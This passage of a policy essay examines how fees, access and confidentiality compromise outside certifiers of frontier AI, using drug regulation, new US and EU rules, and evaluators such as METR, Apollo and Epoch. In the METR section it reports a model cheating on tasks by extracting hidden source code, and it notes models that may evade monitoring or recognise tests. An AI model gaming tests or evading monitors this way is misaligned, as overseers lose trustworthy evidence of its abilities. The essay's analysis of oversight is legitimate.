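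Some of the bargaining concerned how the FDA looks for harm after approving a drug. Its Sentinel system searches health records and insurance claims for signs that an approved drug is dangerous. In December 2025 industry representatives made a counterproposal to the FDA's plans for post-market safety. On 28 January 2026 negotiators from the trade associations PhRMA and BIO, including staff of Johnson & Johnson and Amgen, discussed the wording and resources with the agency, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2026). The regulated companies were thus negotiating over the budget for finding faults in their own products, which affects *q*, the chance that someone exposes a bad approval. Companies can have fair questions about what such a system costs, and a counterproposal doesn't prove that they weakened it.

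Earlier fee deals had shaped the agency's work in a similar way. The first two, from 1993 to 2002, put fee money into reviewing drugs before approval, and only the third allowed limited spending on safety after approval. The FDA still can't use these fees to check advertising for drugs already on sale. An agency can become very good at the work its payers fund and stay weak at the rest, even if no reviewer favours any company.

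The industry can also change proposals it dislikes. The FDA had wanted to charge companies $10 million if they ran a drug's first human trial abroad. By April 2026 the proposal had become a $2 million discount for running it in the United States, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). The change suggests how much bargaining power the fee-paying companies have, though it isn't evidence of lower safety standards, since the dispute was about where companies invest.

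At the 2025 public meeting, BIO argued that fees are "NEVER tied to review outcomes" and that the programme can't alter the legal standard for approval. Both points are correct under the rules, and they exclude the kind of pressure that banks put on rating agencies. But they don't address industry's influence over how long a review may take or how many people the FDA can hire to monitor drugs after approval.

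The industry also has a lot to lose from a failed renewal, since its applications would sit in a queue, and this gives the FDA some bargaining power. Cuts in public funding weaken the FDA's position. In 2025 the Trump administration eliminated 3,500 FDA posts, nearly a fifth of the workforce, according to ITIF's *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025). If public spending on drug review fell below the legal minimum, the FDA would also lose the use of the fees.

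### Aducanumab

Critics most often cite the approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. Biogen stopped its two main trials in March 2019 after an early analysis predicted that they would fail. Fuller data then suggested that a high dose had slightly slowed patients' decline in one trial but not in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug anyway on 7 June 2021, the day of its review deadline. It used accelerated approval, which lets a drug onto the market based on its effect on a stand-in measure, in this case the amount of amyloid protein in the brain.

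*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval*, a December 2022 report by the staff of two House committees, found that FDA and Biogen staff held at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in the year from July 2019, and that the agency did not keep proper records of all of them. The two sides also worked together on a joint briefing document for the advisers who were supposed to judge the drug independently. The FDA considered ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to the accelerated route in about three weeks. The agency maintained that it based its decision on the scientific evidence.

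This is good evidence that some reviewers had become too close to the company. Their closeness resembles the cultural capture that Kwak described in bank regulation. FDA reviewers also sometimes go on to work for drug companies, which may be relevant.

The case is much weaker as evidence against the fees. Biogen's application fee was about $2.9 million, the same as for any other application with clinical data that year, so the fee can't explain why Biogen was treated unusually. The decision was also unusual for the FDA. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, found that the FDA mostly follows its advisers and is usually more cautious than they are when it disagrees. The European Medicines Agency, which also gets most of its budget from industry fees, recommended refusing aducanumab in December 2021.

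The accelerated route is a rival explanation, because it has let other weak drugs through. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* describes two. The FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because of a modest effect on tumour growth, and revoked that approval in 2011 after a further trial found that patients lived no longer. It approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011 and withdrew the approval only in 2023. Alzheimer's patients had few other options, and their advocates were campaigning for aducanumab, so the FDA might have approved it even if taxes had funded the agency's entire budget.

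Comparing many drugs would help, but testing whether the FDA is easier on applicants that pay fees than on those that are exempt would miss the fees' effect. Any effect would come from the agency's dependence on the whole industry, so it would influence the reviews of exempt drugs too. A better study would compare agencies, or periods, that differ in how much they rely on fees but otherwise review similar drugs to similar standards, though these are hard to find.

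### If labs paid for a public AI evaluator

Companies can't shop for a lenient certifier if they can't choose who certifies them and the fee doesn't depend on passing. But the FDA's experience suggests that industry influence then shifts to budgets, timetables and performance goals. A public AI evaluator funded by lab fees should expect the same. It would also need a legal monopoly like the FDA's. A drug company accepts a refusal because it can't sell the drug without approval. If labs could release a model without the evaluator's consent, or choose a private certifier, they could again threaten to withdraw their business.

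Dependence on fees would be more dangerous for an AI evaluator than for the FDA because there are so few labs. The FDA spreads its yearly charge over nearly 3,000 products. If six labs shared the cost of an AI evaluator equally, each would supply about 17% of its budget, and the evaluator would have to plan for layoffs whenever a lab merged with another or stopped building frontier models. Six labs could also agree on a common negotiating position far more easily than a whole industry could. Pooling the fees would prevent a lab from paying for its own assessment, but it wouldn't solve either problem.

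A legislature could remove the most obvious source of pressure by making the fee permanent and setting it by formula, so that the evaluator doesn't need its payers' agreement every five years. The labs could still comment on the goals in public, alongside everyone else. Any public funding the law requires should be set as a share of the evaluator's spending, because the FDA's minimum, which rises only with prices, has let the public share shrink to less than a quarter. The fee should also pay from the start for checks on models already in use, since the drug industry's fees didn't fund the equivalent work for their first decade.

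Deadlines are harder to get right. Labs release models every few months, so a ten-month review would be unworkable, and an evaluator may have only weeks. The evaluator could at least pause the deadline while a lab delays access, and extend the review when a test finds something unexpected. The FDA's proposed letter for 2028 to 2032 allows a discretionary one-time deadline extension. Cohen, Gurun and Li suggest holding back some of the drugs an agency approves in a rush and reviewing them again before they go on sale. An AI evaluator could do the same with models it passes in the last days before a deadline.

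Funding the evaluator entirely from taxes would avoid the bargain with the labs, but it could leave the evaluator short of staff. In 1991, when the FDA was funded by taxes, an average review took almost three years because the agency had too few reviewers. An AI evaluator with the same shortage would either delay useful models or approve them with little testing. The labs could also lobby the legislators who set its budget.

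## What AI laws and agreements now require of certifiers

The main American and European schemes for checking frontier AI rely mostly on private certifiers, and labs usually choose their own. None of the schemes gives a public evaluator a monopoly like the FDA's. Recent US laws and bills use the term independent verification organisation (IVO) for a private body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems or labs.

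### California's two laws

Two California bills became law on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors, and SB 813 creates a higher rank, the IVO, that auditors can apply for. (Some essays from July 2026 describe SB 813 as dead, but the legislature later passed an amended version.) The state's Government Operations Agency will run both schemes. It must set the criteria for IVOs by 1 January 2028 and open the register by 1 January 2029.

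The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lets an IVO take payment from the company it assesses at "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. In the rule for when leniency is profitable, this sets *F* to zero but does not change *R*, the larger temptation in the worked example.

An IVO must also be independent of the company in its operations and management, and the company must not control its conclusions. Unlike the EU's rules for ship classification societies, the law does not limit how much of an IVO's income may come from one client. The agency could add such a limit, since it must consider whether an IVO keeps its financial relationships from affecting its judgement.

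The legislature narrowed what the audits cover. An earlier version of SB 813 defined an audit as a check on whether an AI system met the minimum safety, efficacy, reliability or security requirements in state law. The enacted version defines it as a check on the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply. A lab could have a well-documented procedure for testing whether its models help people make weapons, follow it every time, and still release a model that helps them. The narrower definition may simply reflect California law, which requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework but sets few technical limits on the models.

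The legislature also dropped a liability shield. In the first AI version of the bill, a developer sued for personal injury or property damage could have defended itself by showing that a designated body had certified the model. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. Under the enacted law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. The shield would have made a certificate far more valuable to labs, giving them more reason to look for a lenient certifier.

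No company has to hire an IVO. This protects labs from a shortage of certifiers like the one in the EU's medical device system, but it also lets a lab facing a strict IVO go without one. A shipowner that went without certification would lose most of its customers, whereas a lab would lose little unless its customers, insurers or the courts came to expect the certificate.

SB 813 also gives the industry a part in writing the criteria, by requiring the agency to convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The engineers have knowledge the agency needs, and rival companies have good reason to object to a rule that favours one of them, but less reason to object to one that makes certification easier for them all. The same problem arises when drug companies negotiate jointly with the FDA.

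AB 1405 is stricter about who may conduct audits. From 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct one of these audits without registering, according to the official digest of the enacted law in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The auditor gives its report to the client. An IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods, governance and funding, but that report does not cover what it found at each company.

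The law's limits on job moves became much weaker as the bill went through the legislature. Earlier versions barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company they had worked for in the previous 12 months. According to the digest, the enacted law bars auditors from seeking, negotiating for or accepting a job with the client while taking part in the audit, so an auditor could presumably apply to the lab the day after finishing. A more general rule forbids an audit if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence, which might still exclude some recent employees of the lab.

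The agency can investigate registered auditors, remove them from the register and refer them to the state's attorney general. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the register's website, and auditing firms may not retaliate against employees who report wrongdoing. That protection may be important because a junior auditor is often the only outsider who knows that a firm softened a finding. Licensed accountants can be exempt from some of the independence and disclosure rules if they meet certain conditions, and the state's accountancy board handles complaints against them.

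### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would require outside assessment. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It entered the House on 23 July 2026 and was still before two committees in early September. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump opposes federal AI legislation.

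The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two levels of assessment. In one, a "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would check whether the lab complies with its own published framework for managing catastrophic risks, so a lab that promised little could pass easily. The bill would prohibit the auditor and the lab from having a financial interest in each other, and would prohibit payment that depends on the result. The lab would receive the report and have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

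The second level addresses that weakness by also requiring "very large" developers to hire a licensed IVO, which would judge whether the framework and the lab's conduct are adequate. A developer would count as very large if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The IVO would review models the lab uses only in-house as well as those it releases.

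If an IVO finishes a critical report on 1 March, it must send the report at the same time to the lab and to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The lab has until 15 March to tell the IVO what it will do about the problems, and the IVO then has a week to give a signed opinion on whether the lab's response is enough. By 31 March the lab must send that opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The next report is due within six months, or within seven days if the IVO learns something that overturns its earlier conclusion.

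Sending the report to the lab and the government at the same time prevents the lab from negotiating over a finished report before the government sees it. The lab could still argue over a draft, since the bill doesn't bar the IVO from sharing one. The lab may also impose reasonable security and confidentiality rules on the IVO, whose report must describe any material limits on its access.

A bad report would not by itself stop a lab from releasing a model. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. Otherwise, the lab would mainly face bad publicity and a better-informed government. It would therefore gain less from a false pass than a drug company would from a wrongful approval, though the published findings could still drive away customers or lead to a lawsuit.

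The IVO would have to apply a vague standard. A lab's risk mitigation is "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. One IVO might expect a model to speed up medical research and accept a risk that another would reject, and nobody could easily prove either wrong. An IVO could therefore be lenient with little risk to itself, as rating agencies could when they rated mortgage securities.

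The licensing rules partly make up for this. The Under Secretary would have to find that an applicant is independent of the whole AI industry, not just of one client. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified were found to lack acceptable mitigation. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the lab had failed to carry it out. This would give IVOs a strong reason to report problems in writing, but it may also lead some to list every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

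The bill would make IVOs immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. French courts held RINA and TÜV Rheinland liable for careless work, but American courts could not hold an IVO liable for carelessness after a catastrophe. Most of *V*, the loss on exposure, would then depend on whether the Under Secretary was willing to revoke licences.

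Section 5, which sets out the IVO scheme, has no rule about who pays the IVO, and the ban on results-based pay applies only to the yearly auditor. The section also does not limit a lab's freedom to dismiss its IVO. A lab that disliked the March report could hire another licensed IVO before the next report was due, without giving a reason. The government would still have both reports and could compare them. The new IVO could ask the lab for the old report, which the lab must keep for at least five years, but the old IVO would have no duty to brief its successor. The Under Secretary must write rules on conflicts of interest and funding within 180 days and could perhaps use them to close some of these gaps.

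The bill's timing and scope rules could also cause trouble. The duty to retain an IVO begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with capacity to accept an engagement. This is better than a fixed date, but a small IVO with room for only one client would start that year for every very large lab. The bill also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and lets the Under Secretary raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, some of those models could fall outside the scheme.

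The bill includes some checks on the certifiers. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. If a different IVO did this assessment, it would serve as a back-check on the first. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how independent the IVOs are and what threatens their independence.

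The bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning outside audits of catastrophic risk. California's two laws might largely survive, since they regulate auditors and don't require any developer to hire one.

### The White House accord

While the bill waits in committee, the most immediate commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

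The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended (accord wording as quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026). The auditor reports to the board committee, and the accord does not require the company to publish the findings or give them to the government. An honest committee could make good use of a critical report, but its members owe their duties to the company, and nobody outside would know if they ignored it.

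Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no mechanism for enforcing it. The signatories accepted that turning the commitments into law might eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

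Under the dates the companies agreed in December, they will hire their auditors before they have to set the standards the auditors will need. Stan reported that each company must hire its auditor, form its internal team and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then. An auditor hired in December may therefore have no settled standards to audit against for its first month. If the company asks the auditor to help write them, the auditor will later be judging its own work.

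The accord does not define independence, so it would allow this. Desai, whose firm sells such assessments, gives the similar example of a company hiring the firm that helped design its controls to evaluate them. Two companies could also meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before starting work, use defined criteria, and submit to independent quality review.

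Evaluators had proposed a definition before the companies signed. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on 18 September and signed by more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations, called on every frontier lab to let outside evaluators work inside it. It said that evaluators should keep full editorial control, and that no frontier lab should own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or pay it according to its findings. The condition on other business goes further than California's law, and it would remove one of the main ways a lab can still reward leniency when the fee is fixed. Some of the paper's signatories would presumably gain work from this arrangement, although they would also lose some because of the conditions.

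### Notified bodies and the code of practice in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 extends the notified-body system from products such as breast implants to some AI systems. The Act classes uses of AI such as hiring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification as high-risk. For most high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own system. A notified body must assess some biometric systems, chiefly where the provider has not fully applied the EU's harmonised standards, and AI in products that already require a notified body, such as many medical devices.

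Under the EU AI Act, the provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, as with medical devices. A notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and may not sell consultancy that would compromise its judgement. It must tell other notified bodies when it refuses a certificate, and the national authority that designated it can suspend or withdraw the designation. The Act limits certificates to four or five years, depending on the type of system.

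The rules on notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but the duties that would bring them clients were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

None of this applies to a frontier model as such. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, poses such a risk. Providers of these models must evaluate them and reduce the risks, but they need no certificate. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, so the lab does not choose the evaluator.

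A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. A signatory can skip the external tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory looks early for qualified evaluators and finds none. The code gives an open call lasting 20 business days as an example of a reasonable search.

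The second exception is a sensible response to the shortage of evaluators, but it leaves the lab to run the search and decide who is qualified. A lab that wanted to avoid scrutiny could offer a low fee or poor access and then report that nobody suitable had applied. The code still requires the lab to explain itself to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to allow for the extra uncertainty when judging whether the risk is acceptable. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025, so not every major lab has promised external evaluation under it.

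### Certificates that labs can already buy

A lab can now get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. The certifier examines documents, interviews staff and checks whether the organisation follows its own procedures. Certificates typically last three years, with a smaller audit each year.

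A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), sets requirements for the certifiers, such as what their auditors must know about AI. It builds on older rules for all certifiers of management systems, which forbid them to sell consultancy on the systems they certify. An accreditor can check a certifier against these rules and withdraw its accreditation, but the client chooses and pays the certifier.

The certificate is useful evidence that someone at the company is responsible for AI risks and that the company reviews them regularly, but not that any particular model is safe. The company defines which of its activities the certificate covers and sets its own objectives, so a cautious lab and a reckless one could both hold it. A certifier can do everything the standard requires without testing whether a model can help an attacker. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate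 from Schellman, the firm that Desai runs.

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), comes closer to testing the technology. Its certification includes technical tests of the agent, repeated every quarter. This suits a product that changes often, and none of the other schemes tests as frequently. The company behind the standard also arranges insurance for agents. Desai reports that the American accountants' institute, AICPA, now offers AIUC-1 together with SOC 2, an established examination of how a company protects its customers' data. But the certificate is for businesses that sell or use a particular agent. It would not show whether the lab that trained the underlying model had protected it from theft, or what the lab's unreleased models can do.

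### Who can dismiss whom

The table shows how much control the client keeps under each scheme. The last column gives the outside body, if any, that can take away a certifier's right to do the work.

| Scheme | Who chooses the certifier | Who pays | Who receives the report | What independence means | Who can remove the certifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 (enacted, not yet operating) | Client | Client, but not by result | Client | No operational or management dependence; no job-seeking with the client during the audit | Government Operations Agency |
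| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit (bill) | Lab | Lab, but not by result | Lab, which publishes a redacted copy and sends one to government | Neither side has a financial interest in the other | Nobody, as there is no licence |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO (bill) | Lab, from licensed IVOs | Not stated, presumably the lab | Lab and government at the same time; public gets a redacted copy | Independence from the AI industry, with details left to regulations | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
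| White House accord (voluntary) | Lab | Not stated, presumably the lab | Board committee | Not defined | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, notified bodies | Provider, in most cases | Provider | Provider; authorities learn of certificates granted and refused | No economic interest in the system, no ties to competitors, no conflicting consultancy | National authority |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Lab | Not stated, presumably the lab | Lab, which passes available reports to the AI Office | External, independent and qualified | Nobody, as there is no licence |
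| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | Client | Client | Client | Impartiality rules, including no consultancy on the system | Accreditor |

Where the last column lists an outside body, that body can punish a certifier for being too lax, but none of the schemes stops a lab from dropping a certifier for being too strict. A licence that the government can revoke adds to *V*, but the certifier still faces *R* every time its contract comes up for renewal, and a lab that is unhappy with a certifier will usually act sooner than a regulator that suspects a problem.

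American securities law has a modest remedy for the same problem in financial auditing. A listed company that changes its auditor must announce the change within four business days and disclose any significant disagreements with the old one. The departing auditor must write a public letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account. The company can still switch, but investors hear from both sides. A similar rule for IVOs would cost very little, and the Under Secretary might be able to introduce it by regulation if the FRONTIER Act passed as drafted.

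## How outside evaluators depend on the labs they assess

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, so no lab can punish it by withholding payment. But METR needs labs to let it test models before release, and it uses large amounts of computing power that they provide for free.

METR and similar groups mostly evaluate models and don't certify them, but they are obvious candidates to become certifiers. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) names METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio among the organisations that already have much of the expertise IVOs would need. (Freedman runs Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs.) If these groups become certifiers, they will bring their existing relationships with the labs.

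### Access and time

*How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen METR reports on particular models since March 2023. METR produced twelve of them in partnership with a lab, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download, so METR did not need their developers to give it access.

An evaluator that fell out with OpenAI could still test OpenAI's models after release, as any customer can, but it would have much less information. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the finished model, a "railfree" version, and the raw chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working through a problem. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire and told METR about incidents inside the company.

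Access to a model's chain of thought can make a large difference to an evaluation. METR estimates how long a software task a model can complete half the time, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on these tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and above 270 hours, beyond what its tasks can reliably measure, if it counted them as successes. An evaluator that saw only final answers would probably have missed some of the cheating.

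METR also had to rely on OpenAI to decide which internal incidents to share. METR took the sharing as a good sign, since a company that detects and reports ordinary misbehaviour may also catch worse. But it added that future models might learn to evade monitoring, and that outsiders can't rule this out without deep access to a lab's internal systems. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, has also written that outside evaluators face significant limits on access.

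Labs also control how much time evaluators get. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given testers only days for some safety evaluations, down from months in the past. The same month, METR said it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple tools.

Giving testers less time usually helps the lab because they are likely to report fewer faults, even if they aren't lenient. If a tester has a 10% chance of finding a particular fault each day, the chance of finding it is 88% in twenty days but only 41% in five.

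An evaluator can refuse to draw a conclusion from too little work. Anthropic described one such refusal in the system card, or report, that it published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people or pursue hidden goals, received an early version less than two weeks before release. Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo decided that it could learn little without much more work and gave no formal assessment, although an evaluator more eager to please the lab could have reported the same tests as a good result.

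### Confidentiality and approval before publication

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the team would check for confidential information and not change the conclusions. METR says it changed neither its conclusions nor its tone. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

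OpenAI had reviewed METR's report on GPT-5 in the same way in August 2025. Sato, a METR employee, listed some of what the published version left out, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI. Sato also said the cuts had not affected the conclusions.

There's no reason to doubt these accounts, and METR deserves credit for disclosing terms that many organisations would have kept private. But a right to block can influence a report even if the lab never uses it, because an evaluator that expects an objection may choose milder words. Readers also see only the reports that labs have approved. If a lab did block one, the agreement might stop the evaluator from saying so.

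The restrictions also cover what staff may say in conversation. Under METR's confidentiality policy, as described in February (METR 2026), employees may comment on labs using only public information. They may point out that a lab's safety policy lacks a particular component, but except in official communication, they should not say that no lab has anything close to some ability. The policy also treats confirming that METR lacks access to a model as a possible slip, because it helps listeners work out which models METR can access.

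Confidentiality rules protect trade secrets, and labs would share far less without them. But if a lab makes a misleading public claim about an unreleased model, the rules may prevent the outsiders best able to correct it from speaking.

### Free computing, paid contracts and donors

METR uses the labs' free computing for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Barnes, METR's founder, has listed free access among the organisation's conflicting incentives, noting that several labs provide it even when METR is not evaluating anything for them. Barnes also described an earlier policy that let METR take donations from lab employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

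METR can be strict because it has other donors. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. It could probably pay for much of the computing it now gets free, but it could not buy early access to a model that a lab refused to share.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks clients, including the labs it evaluates, to pay a fair market price because it wants evaluation to grow into an established industry. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the result, as well as grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a lab may not work on that lab's evaluation.

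Under Apollo's policy, no fee depends on a pass, so *F* is zero, but *R* still includes the hope of further contracts. METR's policy removes both the fee and that hope, but makes METR dependent on donors. Donors may lose interest, and an article in Tech Policy Press argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support the evaluations that frontier AI needs. The article proposes that labs pay into a common fund.

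Some donors also have ties to labs. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress and builds tests for models, lists the larger donations it has received. Coefficient Giving supplied about $47.8 million of the $50.1 million in donations with published amounts. Coefficient's main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. So was Jaan Tallinn, who gave Epoch $600,000 and co-founded the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has supported both Epoch and METR.

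It is hard to say which way these ties would push an evaluator. Moskovitz and Tallinn have spent heavily on reducing AI risks, so an evaluator hoping to please them might be too harsh on labs in general. Their investments in Anthropic are more worrying when an evaluator compares it with its competitors.

Evaluators can also own shares in the industry they assess. Epoch invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks because it expects them to gain value in the scenarios where its work matters most. That may be a sensible hedge for a research group, but a certifier should not hold shares that would fall if it refused to certify a client.

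Labs sometimes buy stakes in evaluators, which a rule against evaluators owning shares in labs would not prevent. In February 2025 Scale AI announced that it had become the first independent evaluator for the US government's AI Safety Institute. Labs could have Scale test their models and then choose whether the institute saw the results, much as a bond issuer can choose which ratings to publish. Four months later Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14.3 billion and hired Scale's chief executive to lead Meta's AI work.

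### FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of original, very difficult mathematics problems. More than sixty mathematicians helped write them, and Epoch kept nearly all the problems secret so that AI developers could not train models on the answers. The best models at the time solved less than 2%.

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems. The same day, Epoch revised its paper on the benchmark to acknowledge OpenAI's support. Until then neither the public nor many of the mathematicians had known that OpenAI was paying for the work.

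A contractor complained about this online in January 2025, and Epoch then explained the arrangement. OpenAI had commissioned the problems, owned them, and had access to most of the questions and solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

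No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke its promise, but a lab can benefit from seeing a test without training on it. For instance, it can try several versions of a model and keep developing the one that scores best. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. That doesn't prove the first result was improper, because the released model was different, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and Epoch had updated the problems.

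Epoch created a holdout set of about fifty problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. This is a good safeguard because it doesn't depend on a promise. If a model did much better on the problems OpenAI had seen in full than on equally hard holdout problems, Epoch would have reason to suspect that the access had helped.

Epoch now publishes a list of its larger collaborations and pledges to disclose sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. When choosing partners, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over what it publishes. It has kept working with OpenAI, which appears on the list again in 2026 for an audit of FrontierMath's data. It has also worked with Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic.

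OpenAI funded a benchmark that other researchers found useful and that Epoch might not otherwise have built. The harm came from the secrecy, because people who read the o3 score in December could not allow for OpenAI's access to the benchmark. A certifier's contract should therefore never let the lab hide that it is a client.

### Government institutes

Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. Neither has to win clients, but both have relied on voluntary agreements with labs for access to unreleased models. *Politico* reported in April 2024 that most leading labs had not yet given the British institute the early access they had promised. By the end of that year, the two institutes had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release.

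The institutes differ in their purposes. The British institute is part of the science ministry, concentrates on serious security risks, and funds outside researchers, including METR. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which renamed it in June 2025 and at the same time told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That duty gives CAISI a reason to find American models safe, regardless of who pays its staff.

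The European Commission's AI Office has a stronger position. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, describes it as the first regulator with binding enforcement powers over frontier AI, starting on 2 August 2026. The office still needs outside expertise, and METR earns a small part of its income by advising it.

### Few clients, each of them large

Most certification markets have many more clients than certifiers. Frontier AI has perhaps half a dozen clients, which changes the numbers in the rule for when a certifier profits from leniency.

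Suppose a certifier's clients pay equal fees totaling $12 million a year, whether they pass or fail. If the certifier fails a client, that client will leave, and the certifier will lose five years of its fees. As in the original example, the certifier would lose $150 million if a false pass were exposed.

| Number of clients | Yearly fee from each | *R* | Leniency pays when *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
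| 60 | $0.2 million | $1 million | 0.7% |
| 6 | $2 million | $10 million | 6.7% |
| 3 | $4 million | $20 million | 13.3% |
| 2 | $6 million | $30 million | 20% |

If the chance of exposure is 10%, a false pass has an expected cost of $15 million. Even if the two certifiers had the same total income and the same standards, the one with six clients would lose money by being lenient, while the one with three would come out $5 million ahead.

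The table probably understates the problem, because a certifier can't shrink easily. It needs secure computers, and specialists the labs also want to hire. If $10 million of its yearly costs are fixed, a certifier with six clients can lose one and still break even. A certifier with three clients that loses one will run a deficit of $2 million a year and may have to close and lose its other two clients as well.

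Relying heavily on one lab matters even when that lab pays the evaluator no fees. Nine of METR's twelve partnership reports cover OpenAI models, so a dispute with OpenAI could end much of METR's early access.

Labs also depend on evaluators to some extent. Few organisations can do this work, and if a lab dropped a respected evaluator just after a critical report, people would ask why. But unless a law requires an outside assessment, the evaluator depends more on the lab than the reverse.

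### Evaluators that published bad news

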